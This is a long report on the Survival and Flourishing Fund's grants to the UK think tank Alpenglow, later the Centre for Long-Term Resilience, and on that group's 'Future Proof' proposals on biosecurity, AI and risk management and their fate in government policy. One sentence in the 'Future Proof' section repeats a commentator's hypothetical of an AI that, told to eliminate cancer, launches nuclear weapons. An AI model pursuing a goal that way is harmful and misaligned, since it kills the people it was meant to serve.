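# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Alpenglow, now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

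## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Alpenglow, and when

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects grant applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival, has a panel of independent assessors review them, and recommends which ones a small number of wealthy donors should fund. Alpenglow, a small British policy organisation now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), has been a regular grantee since 2021. CLTR tries to make governments better prepared for extreme risks, meaning unlikely threats with very high impact, such as an engineered pandemic or a severe AI accident. SFF recommended $2.8 million for CLTR in three rounds from early 2021 to early 2022, and a little over $6 million in total by 2026.

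SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it runs the applications and assessment while the donors decide where their money goes. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its allocation method, the S-process. In the early rounds, SFF also made grants from its own account. By the first half of 2021, Tallinn was supplying more than 97% of the money on its list.

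Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from a Singaporean government conference on AI, also lists him as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and as a former investor director of the AI company DeepMind. In 2020, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he committed to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, each year up to 2024. His obligations therefore rose with the price of ether. He reported $4.3 million of "endpoint" grants, meaning grants to the organisations that do the work, for 2020 and $22 million for 2021, the year of Alpenglow's first two grants.

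Two former civil servants founded Alpenglow to press the UK government to take extreme risks more seriously. The organisation changed its name to CLTR in 2021, but SFF kept using the name of the company behind it, Alpenglow Group Limited. CLTR is easy to confuse with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a separate organisation that SFF also funds. In the second round of 2021, SFF recommended $1,218,000 for CLR and $885,000 for Alpenglow.

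### The date of the first grant

Alpenglow first appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), with $1,013,000 from Tallinn. Some accounts put SFF's first grant to Alpenglow in 2020, but SFF's lists for both of that year's rounds, including the 29 entries in its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), contain no such grant.

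Misdated references may explain the error. The CLTR entry on the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates SFF's announcements for both halves of 2021 to 2020. Stafforini's online bibliography lists SFF's announcement for the first half of 2021 twice, once with the wrong year (*SFF-2021-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*, 2020) and once with the right one (*SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement*, 2021). Anyone who took the amount from SFF's page and the year from one of the faulty references would date the million-dollar grant to 2020.

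SFF's lists of grants are incomplete, so there is a little doubt about what Alpenglow received. In the second 2020 round, any one of the six assessors, called Recommenders, could veto the panel's endorsement of a grant. A Funder (a donor whose money the round allocated) could still pay the grant, but SFF would then leave it off the list.

Even so, Tallinn's own figures make a large unlisted grant in 2020 unlikely. His grants in that year's two rounds add up to about $3.6 million. If he paid them within the year, his reported total of $4.3 million leaves about $0.7 million for everything else, which is less than Alpenglow's first listed grant. A smaller payment is possible, but there is no sign of one.

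### The recommendations from 2021 to 2026

SFF has recommended money for Alpenglow or CLTR in seven rounds. It recommended none in the second round of 2022 or the first of 2023.

| Round | Funder | Recommended amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,013,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2021-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | $885,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2022-H1 | Jaan Tallinn | $908,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
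| 2023-H2 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 | Founders Pledge |
| 2023-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | $60,000 (an earlier grant of $577,000 took its place) | Founders Pledge |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,083,000 | Founders Pledge |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $527,000, plus a matching pledge of $38,000 | Founders Pledge |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $429,000, plus a matching pledge of $650,000 | Founders Pledge |
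| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $3,000 | Founders Pledge |

These are recommendations, and SFF warns in its announcements that some grants may fall through for practical reasons. The first three total $2,806,000. According to the EA Forum entry, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from SFF by June 2022. This matches the total, but the entry relies on SFF's announcements, so it does not confirm that the money arrived.

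The first grant was the third largest in its round and made up roughly a tenth of the listed grants, which total about $9.8 million. Alpenglow's share stayed close to a tenth in the next two rounds, in which its grants ranked fourth and then second. Its share shrank later, as SFF grew. The $1,083,000 recommended in 2024 was again the third largest recommendation, but under 6% of the total. The 2026 figure, even including the matching pledge, is below 2% of the $63.6 million that SFF expected to distribute. By then CLTR had other backers, including Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that recommended £4 million over three years.

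For the 2023 round, SFF's cumulative list has only the $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute and the $60,000 from Tallinn. The full announcement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023) adds a Speculation Grant of $577,000, which CLTR received before the panel had finished. Speculation Grants come from people to whom Tallinn has given a sum to donate at their own discretion. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, put his allowance at $200,000 in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022).

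Under SFF's rules, an early grant counts towards the panel's later recommendation if it is smaller, and replaces it if it is larger. The $577,000 early grant was larger than Tallinn's $60,000 but smaller than the $829,000 from both Funders together, so CLTR's total depends on which figure it is compared with. SFF calculated that early grants exceeded recommendations by $2.51 million across the whole round, and the individual rows add up to that figure only if the $577,000 replaced Tallinn's $60,000. On this reading, the round was worth $1,346,000 to CLTR. A further $226,500 of Tallinn's money came through Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran alongside SFF's with different Recommenders.

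SFF's matching pledges, which it pays only if the organisation raises outside funds, first appear in the 2025 round. They fit Tallinn's description, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), of an experiment to make applicants raise money more widely because SFF's funds had become "ridiculously contested". The pledges were minor for CLTR in 2025 but made up 60% of what SFF offered it in 2026.

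Alpenglow's early grants went through the Centre for Effective Altruism because Alpenglow was a limited company and needed a registered charity to receive the money on its behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required applicants to have charity status or find a charity to host them, and British hosts had to be registered with the Charity Commission. This arrangement was common, and the Centre for Effective Altruism is also listed as the receiving charity for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. From 2023, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, received the grants for CLTR instead. In August 2023 it also published a profile recommending CLTR to donors.

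### How the S-process sets an amount

The name is short for "Simulation Process". Six Recommenders took part in the first round of 2021, and four agreed to be named publicly: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone. For each application, each Recommender enters a curve showing how much good every further dollar would do. In the software the panel used later that year, Recommenders set the curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the last dollar that would be of any use, and the concavity, which is how far the line between those two points bows. They could also put a value on holding money back for a future round. They then met, argued about the applications where they disagreed most, and revised their numbers.

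Funders enter similar curves for the value of deferring to each Recommender, which determine how much money is allocated using each Recommender's curves. The software then gives the Recommenders turns. At each turn, it assigns $1,000 from one Recommender's share to the application with the highest current value on that Recommender's curves, until the money runs out. Funders may make final adjustments before they decide what to pay.

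Suppose, as an invented example, that the value of a dollar falls in a straight line, from v at the first dollar to zero at the last useful dollar L. After x dollars, the next one is worth v(1 − x/L). If funding stops when the next dollar is worth half of v, because other applications then look better, the grant is L/2. An organisation that could use $1 million gets $500,000, and one that could use $200,000 gets $100,000, even though the Recommender rated the first dollar equally highly in both. With a concave curve such as v(1 − (x/L)²), where the value falls slowly at first and then steeply, the grants would be larger, at about $707,000 and $141,000.

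The size of a grant therefore depends a good deal on how much money the Recommenders think an organisation can absorb. Alpenglow's high place on the list may reflect an ambitious budget as much as the Recommenders' high opinion of its work.

A large grant also doesn't imply that the panel agreed. SFF designed the process to favour applications that at least one Recommender is excited about, and warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. If five Recommenders had valued Alpenglow at zero and the sixth had put it first, it would still have received money, up to the sixth one's share. The $1,013,000 grant implies little more than that at least one Recommender with money to direct wanted to fund Alpenglow, that Tallinn did not strike the grant out, and that nobody used the veto, which Recommenders still had in that round.

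### Thin evidence and access to power

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who sat on the panel for the second round of 2021, published a long account of it soon afterwards. That round recommended $885,000 for Alpenglow, so his account is directly relevant to the second grant but only indirectly to the first, which came from a panel with mostly different members.

The panel had $9.6 million to allocate. It met four times, for hours at a stretch, and its members read applications and spoke to applicants between meetings. Mowshowitz thought this was far too little time for the sums involved. Recommenders investigated only some of the organisations, usually with one person spending not very many hours on each. They filled the gaps with impressions they already held and tended to copy earlier funding decisions. Some applicants got six- or seven-figure grants "with remarkably little backing those decisions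 up". Money was also plentiful relative to the applicants. Mowshowitz thought any one Recommender in control of the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore mostly had to clear a threshold, and the size of its grant then depended heavily on how much it could spend.

Mowshowitz was also uneasy about paying for influence. Applicants who promised in general terms to gain influence tended to pass as having a recognised way of doing good, and he doubted that the influence led to anything. He worried more broadly about people who seek money and power for good ends and are changed by the pursuit. He was harshest about groups that raise money from others in the hope of steering it later. These criticisms were of types of applicant, not of Alpenglow in particular, but the doubt about influence can fairly be raised about any organisation whose work is advising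 ministers and officials.

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued the opposite, also in general terms. He says critics of working inside the system collect cases where people kept quiet to protect their influence and something bad followed, but leave out cases where people gained power and used it well. His example is American slavery, which ended because opponents such as Abraham Lincoln won power in a federal government that was then enforcing it. This example shows that the strategy can work, but not how often it does or whether a small think tank is a good way to pursue it.

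A second argument for the grants rests on cost. Governments make the decisions about pandemic preparedness and AI regulation, and no donor can buy those decisions directly. If a team that costs around a million dollars a year improved even one of them, the money would probably have been well spent. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the team would improve one. Tallinn has acknowledged this difficulty. When asked in 2022 about the side effects of one kind of project, he replied that side effects could wipe out the expected value of nearly all work aimed at the long-term future, because such work often aims at results several causal steps away.

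Support from seven rounds with changing panels is probably somewhat better evidence than one Recommender's enthusiasm. But if Recommenders copy earlier decisions, as Mowshowitz observed, seven favourable rounds are much weaker evidence than seven independent judgements.

In the 2024 round, the panels recommended very different amounts for CLTR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes $1,037,000 of CLTR's $1,083,000 to the Main Track, where Alexander was one of six Recommenders, and $8,000 to the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was one of three. The tracks had different briefs and SFF did not publish individual votes, so the gap may have little to do with either man's views on influence. Mowshowitz had in any case become more optimistic about the field. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, he found many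 great opportunities for donors, whereas he had seen few in 2021.

SFF's announcements give no reasons for its grants to Alpenglow or CLTR. The stated purpose of each grant is "general support", which left the organisation free to decide how to spend the money. On its 2020 application form, SFF invited applicants to let reviewers publish their written evaluations but did not require them to agree.

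## The founders and their plan for UK policy on extreme risks, 2019 to 2021

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther left senior jobs in Whitehall in November 2019 to set up Alpenglow, according to *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), Prospect magazine's profile of Dannreuther. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development. He had earlier worked in public affairs, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, according to a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office. According to CSER, she also co-founded HIPE, a grassroots group that helps civil servants do more good in their careers. Both founders became research affiliates of CSER, which Tallinn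 had co-founded.

Their company, Alpenglow Group Limited, dates from 11 November 2019 and has the company number 12308171, according to register data in Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*. It is limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. Its new public name, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was in use by 31 May 2021, when the EA Forum wiki had an entry under it. An editor added the old name to that entry on 3 June.

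### The working model

Alpenglow seems to have made no public statement in 2019 or 2020, so all the evidence for its original plan is later. The earliest outside description appears to be in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), which reports a $100,000 grant from a fund for effective altruism projects. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) then aimed to bring policymakers together with people researching humanity's long-run future. It had also looked briefly at the UK's policies on global development and animal welfare. By that September its remit was narrower. CLTR's *We are hiring for a Head of Risk Management Policy* (2021), a job advertisement, lists safe AI development, pandemic preparedness, and how governments manage such risks.

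Later accounts describe the method in more detail. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page says that urgent business crowds out long-term problems in government, and that CLTR offers officials "extra hands" to deal with those problems. The EA Forum's current wiki entry, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, lists private advice on policy decisions, workshops, and help placing experts in government. These descriptions may make the founders' early intentions look tidier than they were.

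Nathan and Hyams (2021) provide some evidence that quiet advice can work. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, they interviewed 16 people in or close to government in late 2019 and 2020. One interviewee had persuaded a senior aide in the US Congress to take catastrophic risk more seriously. He then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which secured a significant sum for research. Another thought that outsiders can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, which is a reason to start early. But the interviewees' job is to influence policy, and they were describing their own successes, with no count of the failures.

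The founders started in the UK partly because it already had leading research centres on extreme risks, bioscience that rivalled that of the United States, and the 2021 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies. On its *About* page, CLTR describes the UK as a place to test policies that others might copy, a convener of other countries, and an ally of the US and the EU.

Covid-19 made people more aware of extreme risks, though it was not the reason for founding Alpenglow. Dannreuther told Prospect that before the pandemic people often "didn't know all that much about these topics". The government was also about to write new policy. In its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published in March 2021, it promised a national resilience strategy that would cover low-probability catastrophic events. It was also planning an AI strategy and a review of biosecurity.

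### The diagnosis in "Future Proof"

CLTR published its first report on 2 June 2021, a few months after SFF's first grant round for it began. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, set out what the government should do in the following twelve months. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. Eight other specialists contributed sections:

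- Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and Markus Anderljung, from the Future of Humanity Institute
- Jess Whittlestone, Haydn Belfield and Sam Hilton, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Jade Leung, from the AI company OpenAI

Nelson and Leung also sat on CLTR's board.

Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to leaders around the world, and several politicians endorsed it. Some endorsers were close to the project. Lord Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre where three of the contributors worked. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) lists him and another endorser, Lord Browne, as members of the committee that produced it, which had taken evidence from Ord.

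Ord and his co-authors use "extreme risks" to cover both global catastrophes, which many researchers define as killing at least a tenth of humanity, and existential catastrophes, from which humanity could never recover. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 0.2% a year, so a minister who ignores it will almost certainly finish a term of office without such a catastrophe happening.

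Ord's breakdown of the risk explains the report's priorities. *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the Lords committee, puts the risk at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and only 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He calls these rough personal estimates and says other experts will differ. Commenting on the report, UnHerd (2021) illustrated the AI risk with a system told to rid the world of cancer, which might launch nuclear weapons as the easiest solution, since a world without people has no cancer.

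The authors mainly criticised the government for preparing to "fight the last war". Before 2020 it had planned for a flu pandemic but not for a lockdown. In its National Risk Register, the public list of threats to the country, it estimated that new infectious diseases other than flu could cause up to 100 deaths. The authors feared that officials would prepare for another Covid-19 and neglect laboratory leaks and biological weapons, which the Integrated Review barely mentioned. They also said the register's confidential counterpart, the National Security Risk Assessment, tended to leave out future and low-probability risks. Nobody was responsible for checking the quality of departments' plans.

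They divided the risks from AI into deliberate misuse, accidents, and slower structural harms such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. They praised the government for its work on bias and transparency but thought it spent very little on understanding the wider range of dangers.

### The proposals and what they would cost

The authors priced ten of their proposals.

| Proposal | Responsible body | Estimated cost |
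|---|---|---|
| Free computing power for AI safety and socially useful AI research | Not named | £35 million a year |
| Monitoring of AI progress | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, or Alan Turing Institute | £600,000 a year |
| Scheme to bring AI experts into Parliament and the civil service | Possibly the government's Open Innovation Team | £1.5 million a year |
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems | New government AI bodies | £200,000 a year |
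| One body for all biological threats | A new National Centre for Biosecurity, or the UK Health Security Agency | £1 million a year |
| Council and liaison officer linking bioscience and security | New Biosecurity Leadership Council | £1 million a year |
| Prize for a tool to identify unknown pathogens | Not named | £3 million, once |
| New system for managing extreme risks | Departments, a new risk office and an independent institute | £8.3 million a year |
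| Team to test government plans against disaster scenarios | A permanent "red team" | £800,000 a year |
| Safety regulator for military software | Ministry of Defence | £5 million a year |

The annual costs add up to £53.4 million, about two-thirds of it for computing power, but this total seems to count some items twice. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, splits the cost of the new risk system into £4.12 million for staff and £4.14 million for the first reforms. His evidence to the Lords shows that the second sum would pay for AI monitoring, AI experts, the red team and other items that "Future Proof" prices separately. Without the overlap, the total is about £49 million. The prices are also rough. The military software regulator would cost £538,000 a year according to Ord's evidence, but £5 million according to "Future Proof".

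The authors made other proposals without stating a cost. They wanted the Ministry of Defence to commit to keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the UK to seek an international agreement on this. They also wanted more public money for AI safety and biosecurity research, and a treaty on risks to humanity's future.

Under the plan, the Treasury would also lower the discount rate it uses to value future benefits, which would make prevention look like better value. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year, avoiding £1 billion of harm in 30 years' time is worth only about £356 million today.

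### How the main proposals would work

**Managing risk.** The most expensive government reform in the table would set up a system based on a business model called the "three lines of defence". For the risk of a severe AI accident, for example, a unit of three officials in the business department would own the risk and plan for it. A Chief Risk Officer, with a central office of about ten staff, would judge whether the plan was good enough and hold the responsible minister to account. A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would look for weaknesses in the plan and advise the Chief Risk Officer. Ord's costings cover 48 posts in total, with eight such units across government. In his earlier evidence, Ord proposed putting a Deputy National Security Adviser in charge.

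Academics could not afford the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems. The authors thought this pushed research towards short-term aims and away from safety. Under their plan, researchers working on safety or on socially useful applications would get free or subsidised time on suitable machines, which they could also use to examine commercial systems. A monitoring team, of six specialists in Ord's costings, would track who had computing power and talent, how quickly AI was spreading, and its effects on the economy and on catastrophic risk. The aim was to give officials enough warning to regulate before harm occurred. But none of the AI proposals would itself have placed legal duties on the companies developing the most advanced systems.

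On biosecurity, the authors were more willing to regulate business. Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies or make it on a desktop machine, and a malicious buyer could use either route to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Under the proposal, companies would have to check each order against the genetic sequences of known pathogens, and imported DNA would have to meet the same standard. If the industry could not achieve full coverage voluntarily, the UK would push for regulation at home and abroad. Ord went further in his evidence, suggesting that buyers of synthesis machines should need a licence. But one country's rules may move the trade elsewhere. The director of a non-governmental organisation made this point to Nathan and Hyams about safeguards on new technologies, and it is probably why the authors wanted the UK to press for international rules.

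The prize was for software to interpret the results of clinical metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and looks for the closest matches among known pathogens. At about £100 a sample, doctors could use it when standard tests fail. The authors believe it would have immediately identified Covid-19 as a new relative of the SARS virus.

### Would new offices cure the neglect?

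Nathan and Hyams's interviews broadly support the diagnosis. People working on AI and biotechnology policy described governments that act only after disasters, and budgets that favour urgent problems. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The sample was small and grew partly through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. The interviewees also pointed to economic and strategic competition between countries, which a new office in London could do little about.

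They were less encouraging about the proposed solution. Some distrusted systems designed from the top down, and one said that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work", because officials fight over territory and new bodies drift from their purpose.

Ord and his co-authors anticipated a related objection, that their structure would create another isolated institution. They replied that the main problem was accountability, not coordination, because without a Chief Risk Officer nobody is responsible for risk as a whole and more urgent work takes priority. They added an oversight committee to connect the parts, and offered a cheaper alternative in which the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, would do the auditing.

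This is a reasonable answer to the charge of isolation, but it doesn't settle whether the Chief Risk Officer would have any power. Ord's working paper acknowledges that the post would need both "clout" and independence from politics. These are hard to combine, because an official's clout in Whitehall comes largely from ministers' support. "Future Proof" predicts that public concern will fade as the pandemic recedes, and ministers' support could easily fade with it. As a safeguard, "Future Proof" proposes an endowment for the institute, which would protect its budget but not make anyone follow its advice.

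The UK's record is another reason for doubt. *Building National Resilience*, a white paper from the risk managers' association Airmic, says that other countries admired British risk management before Covid-19. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Good procedures didn't help much when the plans assumed the wrong disease. An independent institute might have challenged that assumption, since the official estimate of 100 deaths already conflicted with academic evidence. But the authors themselves warn that this kind of testing can create a false sense of security if the testers don't know the subject or the institutions well.

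Others thought the main fault was secrecy. Researchers quoted in Nottingham Trent University's *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* complained that they could not see the latest National Security Risk Assessment, and wanted a wider range of experts involved. "Future Proof" proposed security clearance for the institute's staff, which would have given more experts access, but not the public.

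A deeper criticism came from researchers at the same two institutes that supplied most of the authors. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, called on researchers of existential risk to diversify their field and make its policy recommendations more democratic. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach rests on moral views that most people do not share. They were criticising the field, not "Future Proof", but the criticism has some force here because a small, like-minded group would have been helping to design, fund and staff part of the state. In his evidence to the Lords, Ord mentioned about £5 million that philanthropists might contribute to the new bodies, and about 20 experts interested in working in them.

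However, most of the plan does not depend on unusual moral views. The authors put the cost of Covid-19 to the public finances at over £300 billion in 2020. If a shock of that size came once a century, the average cost would be more than £3 billion a year. Spending £49 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that average by less than 2%, even ignoring future generations. But the calculation depends on whether the new bodies would achieve even that small reduction, and the authors had little direct evidence that they would.

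### Proposals to check against later policy

1. Make one body responsible for natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats.
2. Require screening of all DNA orders, and regulate synthesis machines.
3. Fund a prize for clinical metagenomics.
4. Set up a government team to monitor AI progress, and recruit technical experts.
5. Give AI safety researchers free computing power.
6. Commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and seek an international agreement.
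7. Appoint a Chief Risk Officer with authority across government.
8. Create an independent institute to audit plans for extreme risks.
9. Lower the Treasury's discount rate.

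## From proposals to government strategies, mid-2021 to 2023

By the end of 2023, the UK government had adopted several of CLTR's biosecurity proposals in some form and written a few of its concerns about military AI into policy. It had not appointed a Chief Risk Officer, which was the main recommendation of "Future Proof".

CLTR's part in these decisions is hard to establish because officials seldom say in print whose advice they took, and many other people were giving similar advice. The best evidence would be a minister or official crediting CLTR, but there seems to be no such statement for any of the policies discussed here. CLTR has described its own role in some of them, and for the rest the only evidence is that a proposal resembles a later policy.

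### New staff and other donors

When "Future Proof" came out, CLTR consisted of Mercer and Dannreuther. In December 2021 it announced its first two employees and a plan to grow to six people by the following summer (*CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*). Gabriella Overödder, a former head of Effective Altruism Sweden, came to run operations. Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to "Future Proof", joined in March 2022 to lead AI policy. She had been deputy director of an AI programme at Cambridge and had advised two government bodies, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

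Cassidy Nelson, another contributor and a member of CLTR's board, was its head of biosecurity policy by June 2023. According to CLTR's announcement, *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*, she had worked as a public health doctor in Australia and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both women brought expertise and contacts from elsewhere, which makes it harder to separate CLTR's influence from theirs.

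SFF was still CLTR's main known funder. The EA Forum entry, citing CLTR's 2022 annual report, lists over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, which funds work on global threats such as synthetic biology and advanced AI. With the $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, these sums total about $1.4 million at 2022 exchange rates, compared with $2.8 million from SFF. About two-thirds of CLTR's known early funding therefore came from Tallinn.

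Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023 and also funded it. In *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, Founders Pledge describes its grantees as organisations it has vetted for their "potential to create outsized impact". This judgement about what CLTR might achieve adds little to the evidence on what CLTR had already changed.

### Ministers put off a Chief Risk Officer

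In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk planning called for a Government Chief Risk Officer to lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparedness and publish its own analysis. In effect, the committee combined two bodies that Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther had proposed separately, the central risk office and the independent institute. Like them, it also criticised the Treasury's discount rate for discouraging spending on prevention.

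Ord, Nelson, Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and Sam Hilton all gave evidence to the committee, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk names Whittlestone among its researchers who contributed. These six collaborators of CLTR were among the eleven people who worked on "Future Proof", but they did not represent CLTR before the committee. Neither CLTR nor its founders appear in the list of witnesses.

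They were a small part of an inquiry in which the committee heard 85 witnesses in person and received 99 written submissions. Several other witnesses, including the former cabinet minister Sir Oliver Letwin, wanted an independent body. He argued that no resilience minister would have the rank to make the Chancellor and Prime Minister spend money on something that wasn't happening. The link to CLTR is therefore a resemblance, which the overlap of people strengthens a little.

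Senior civil servants objected almost at once. Alex Chisholm, the top official at the Cabinet Office, told MPs that the new post could blur accountability and encourage buck-passing, according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer*. Ord and his co-authors had argued the opposite, and MPs sided with them. In a report quoted in Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, the MPs complained that no one in government was responsible for checking whether every department was prepared.

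Both positions have some merit. A department may rely on a central officer to consider risks if it knows the officer will check its plans, but if nobody checks them, it can neglect an unlikely risk for years without anyone noticing.

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted the principle of stronger accountability but postponed the decision to wait for a review of crisis management and the Covid-19 inquiry. They also wrote that they had "identified separately" many of the improvements the Lords wanted, through internal reviews and other reports. If so, outsiders made less difference than the similarity of the proposals suggests. But governments have a motive to present reforms as their own idea, so this is weak evidence against CLTR's influence.

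The wider resilience strategy also shrank, and the government published a Resilience Framework instead in December 2022. In 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible, had called for a "fundamental step change". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes her as saying that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity". This seems to be the closest a minister came to naming the source of such ideas.

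In *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, Ginns and Dannreuther (2022) welcomed the framework with reservations. James Ginns was head of risk management policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). The government had created a Head of Resilience, promised a clear owner for every risk, and extended the period covered by its confidential risk assessment from two years to five for some risks. CLTR wanted the assessment to cover 15 to 25 years for catastrophic risks that build up slowly. It also wanted more attention to AI and biosecurity.

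The longer period addresses a complaint in "Future Proof" that the assessment left out future risks. But the Cabinet Office had also commissioned a review from the Royal Academy of Engineering and consulted several hundred people, so there is no particular reason to credit CLTR with the change.

In March 2023, Ginns complained to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the government had not adopted a Chief Risk Officer, an independent resilience institute or the three lines of defence (*UK Resilience*, 2023, transcript). Another witness, Lord Harris, doubted that the new resilience director had enough authority, because she reported to two superiors. The doubts about a Chief Risk Officer's authority thus applied equally to the more junior post that the government created instead.

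### Military AI: some wording, but no new regulator

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy on 15 June 2022, three months after Whittlestone joined CLTR. The following week, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues reported in a commentary, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy and worked with the ministry on how to organise the management of AI risks. This is CLTR's own account, but it is specific and public, and the ministry could easily have contradicted it.

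The table compares the final wording in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) with what CLTR and its collaborators had asked for.

| Request | The ministry's position in June 2022 | Evidence of CLTR's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Take extreme risks from AI seriously | A promise to keep a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise" | Claimed by CLTR and its co-authors |
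| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever the use of AI | Resemblance only |
| Seek an international agreement on AI in nuclear command | A promise to seek dialogue that reduces the risk of miscalculation | Resemblance only |
| Create a safety regulator for military software | Continued use of existing safety rules | Request not met |

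CLTR has the best claim to the first item. "Existential" is an unusual word for a defence ministry to use about AI, but it was common among the researchers who had commented on the drafts. The promise came with no staff, budget or deadline, though, and Whittlestone and colleagues themselves found it unclear how the ministry would spot such risks. They suggested a panel of specialists in extreme risks and offered to help set it up.

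The nuclear commitment is weaker than it looks because it would allow an AI system to analyse satellite data and advise the Prime Minister that a missile attack had begun, as long as the Prime Minister made the decision. "Future Proof" proposed a rule that would probably have prohibited this use of AI. Whittlestone and her co-authors did not list the nuclear commitment among those that reflected their advice.

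They worried most about speed, because the ministry wanted to adopt AI "at pace" while relying on safety procedures designed for ordinary software. Testing a simple statistical model before use remains informative because the model stays the same once engineers have fitted it to data, but a system that keeps learning in the field may behave differently from the version they tested. They wanted the ministry to explain when it would judge AI too risky to use, to hire specialists in AI safety, and to adopt the three lines of defence.

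CLTR would have to share any credit. Of the seven authors, five worked at the Cambridge centre and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Whittlestone had been at Cambridge until that spring. The Cambridge researchers might well have commented on the drafts without CLTR, although a full-time policy specialist in London probably made it easier to stay in contact.

### Biosecurity: the closest match

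In the Integrated Review of March 2021, three months before "Future Proof", ministers promised to update the 2018 biosecurity strategy, so CLTR did not cause the government to write a new one. The UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), a summary of the later consultation, confirms this promise. The consultation closed in April 2022 with 118 responses, nearly half of them from academia, according to the law firm Freshfields' *UK biological security strategy*.

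CLTR took part in this consultation and then in a series of round-table discussions with the Cabinet Office's biosecurity team. *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) described this role within days of the strategy's publication on 12 June 2023, and listed several commitments that reflected recommendations by CLTR or its co-authors' organisations. Anyone could answer the consultation, so the round tables are better evidence that officials wanted to hear from CLTR.

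*UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, a statement to Parliament by the Deputy Prime Minister (Dowden, 2023), gives the government's account, and the UK Government's press release *Dowden* gives more detail. The government aimed for the UK to be resilient to the whole range of biological threats by 2030.

| Proposal in "Future Proof" | Government commitment in June 2023 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| One body for all biological threats | A lead minister, a senior official for biosecurity and a Cabinet Office task force, with departments sharing out 15 goals | Partial |
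| Biosecurity Leadership Council | UK Biosecurity Leadership Council of academic and industry leaders | Close, with the same name |
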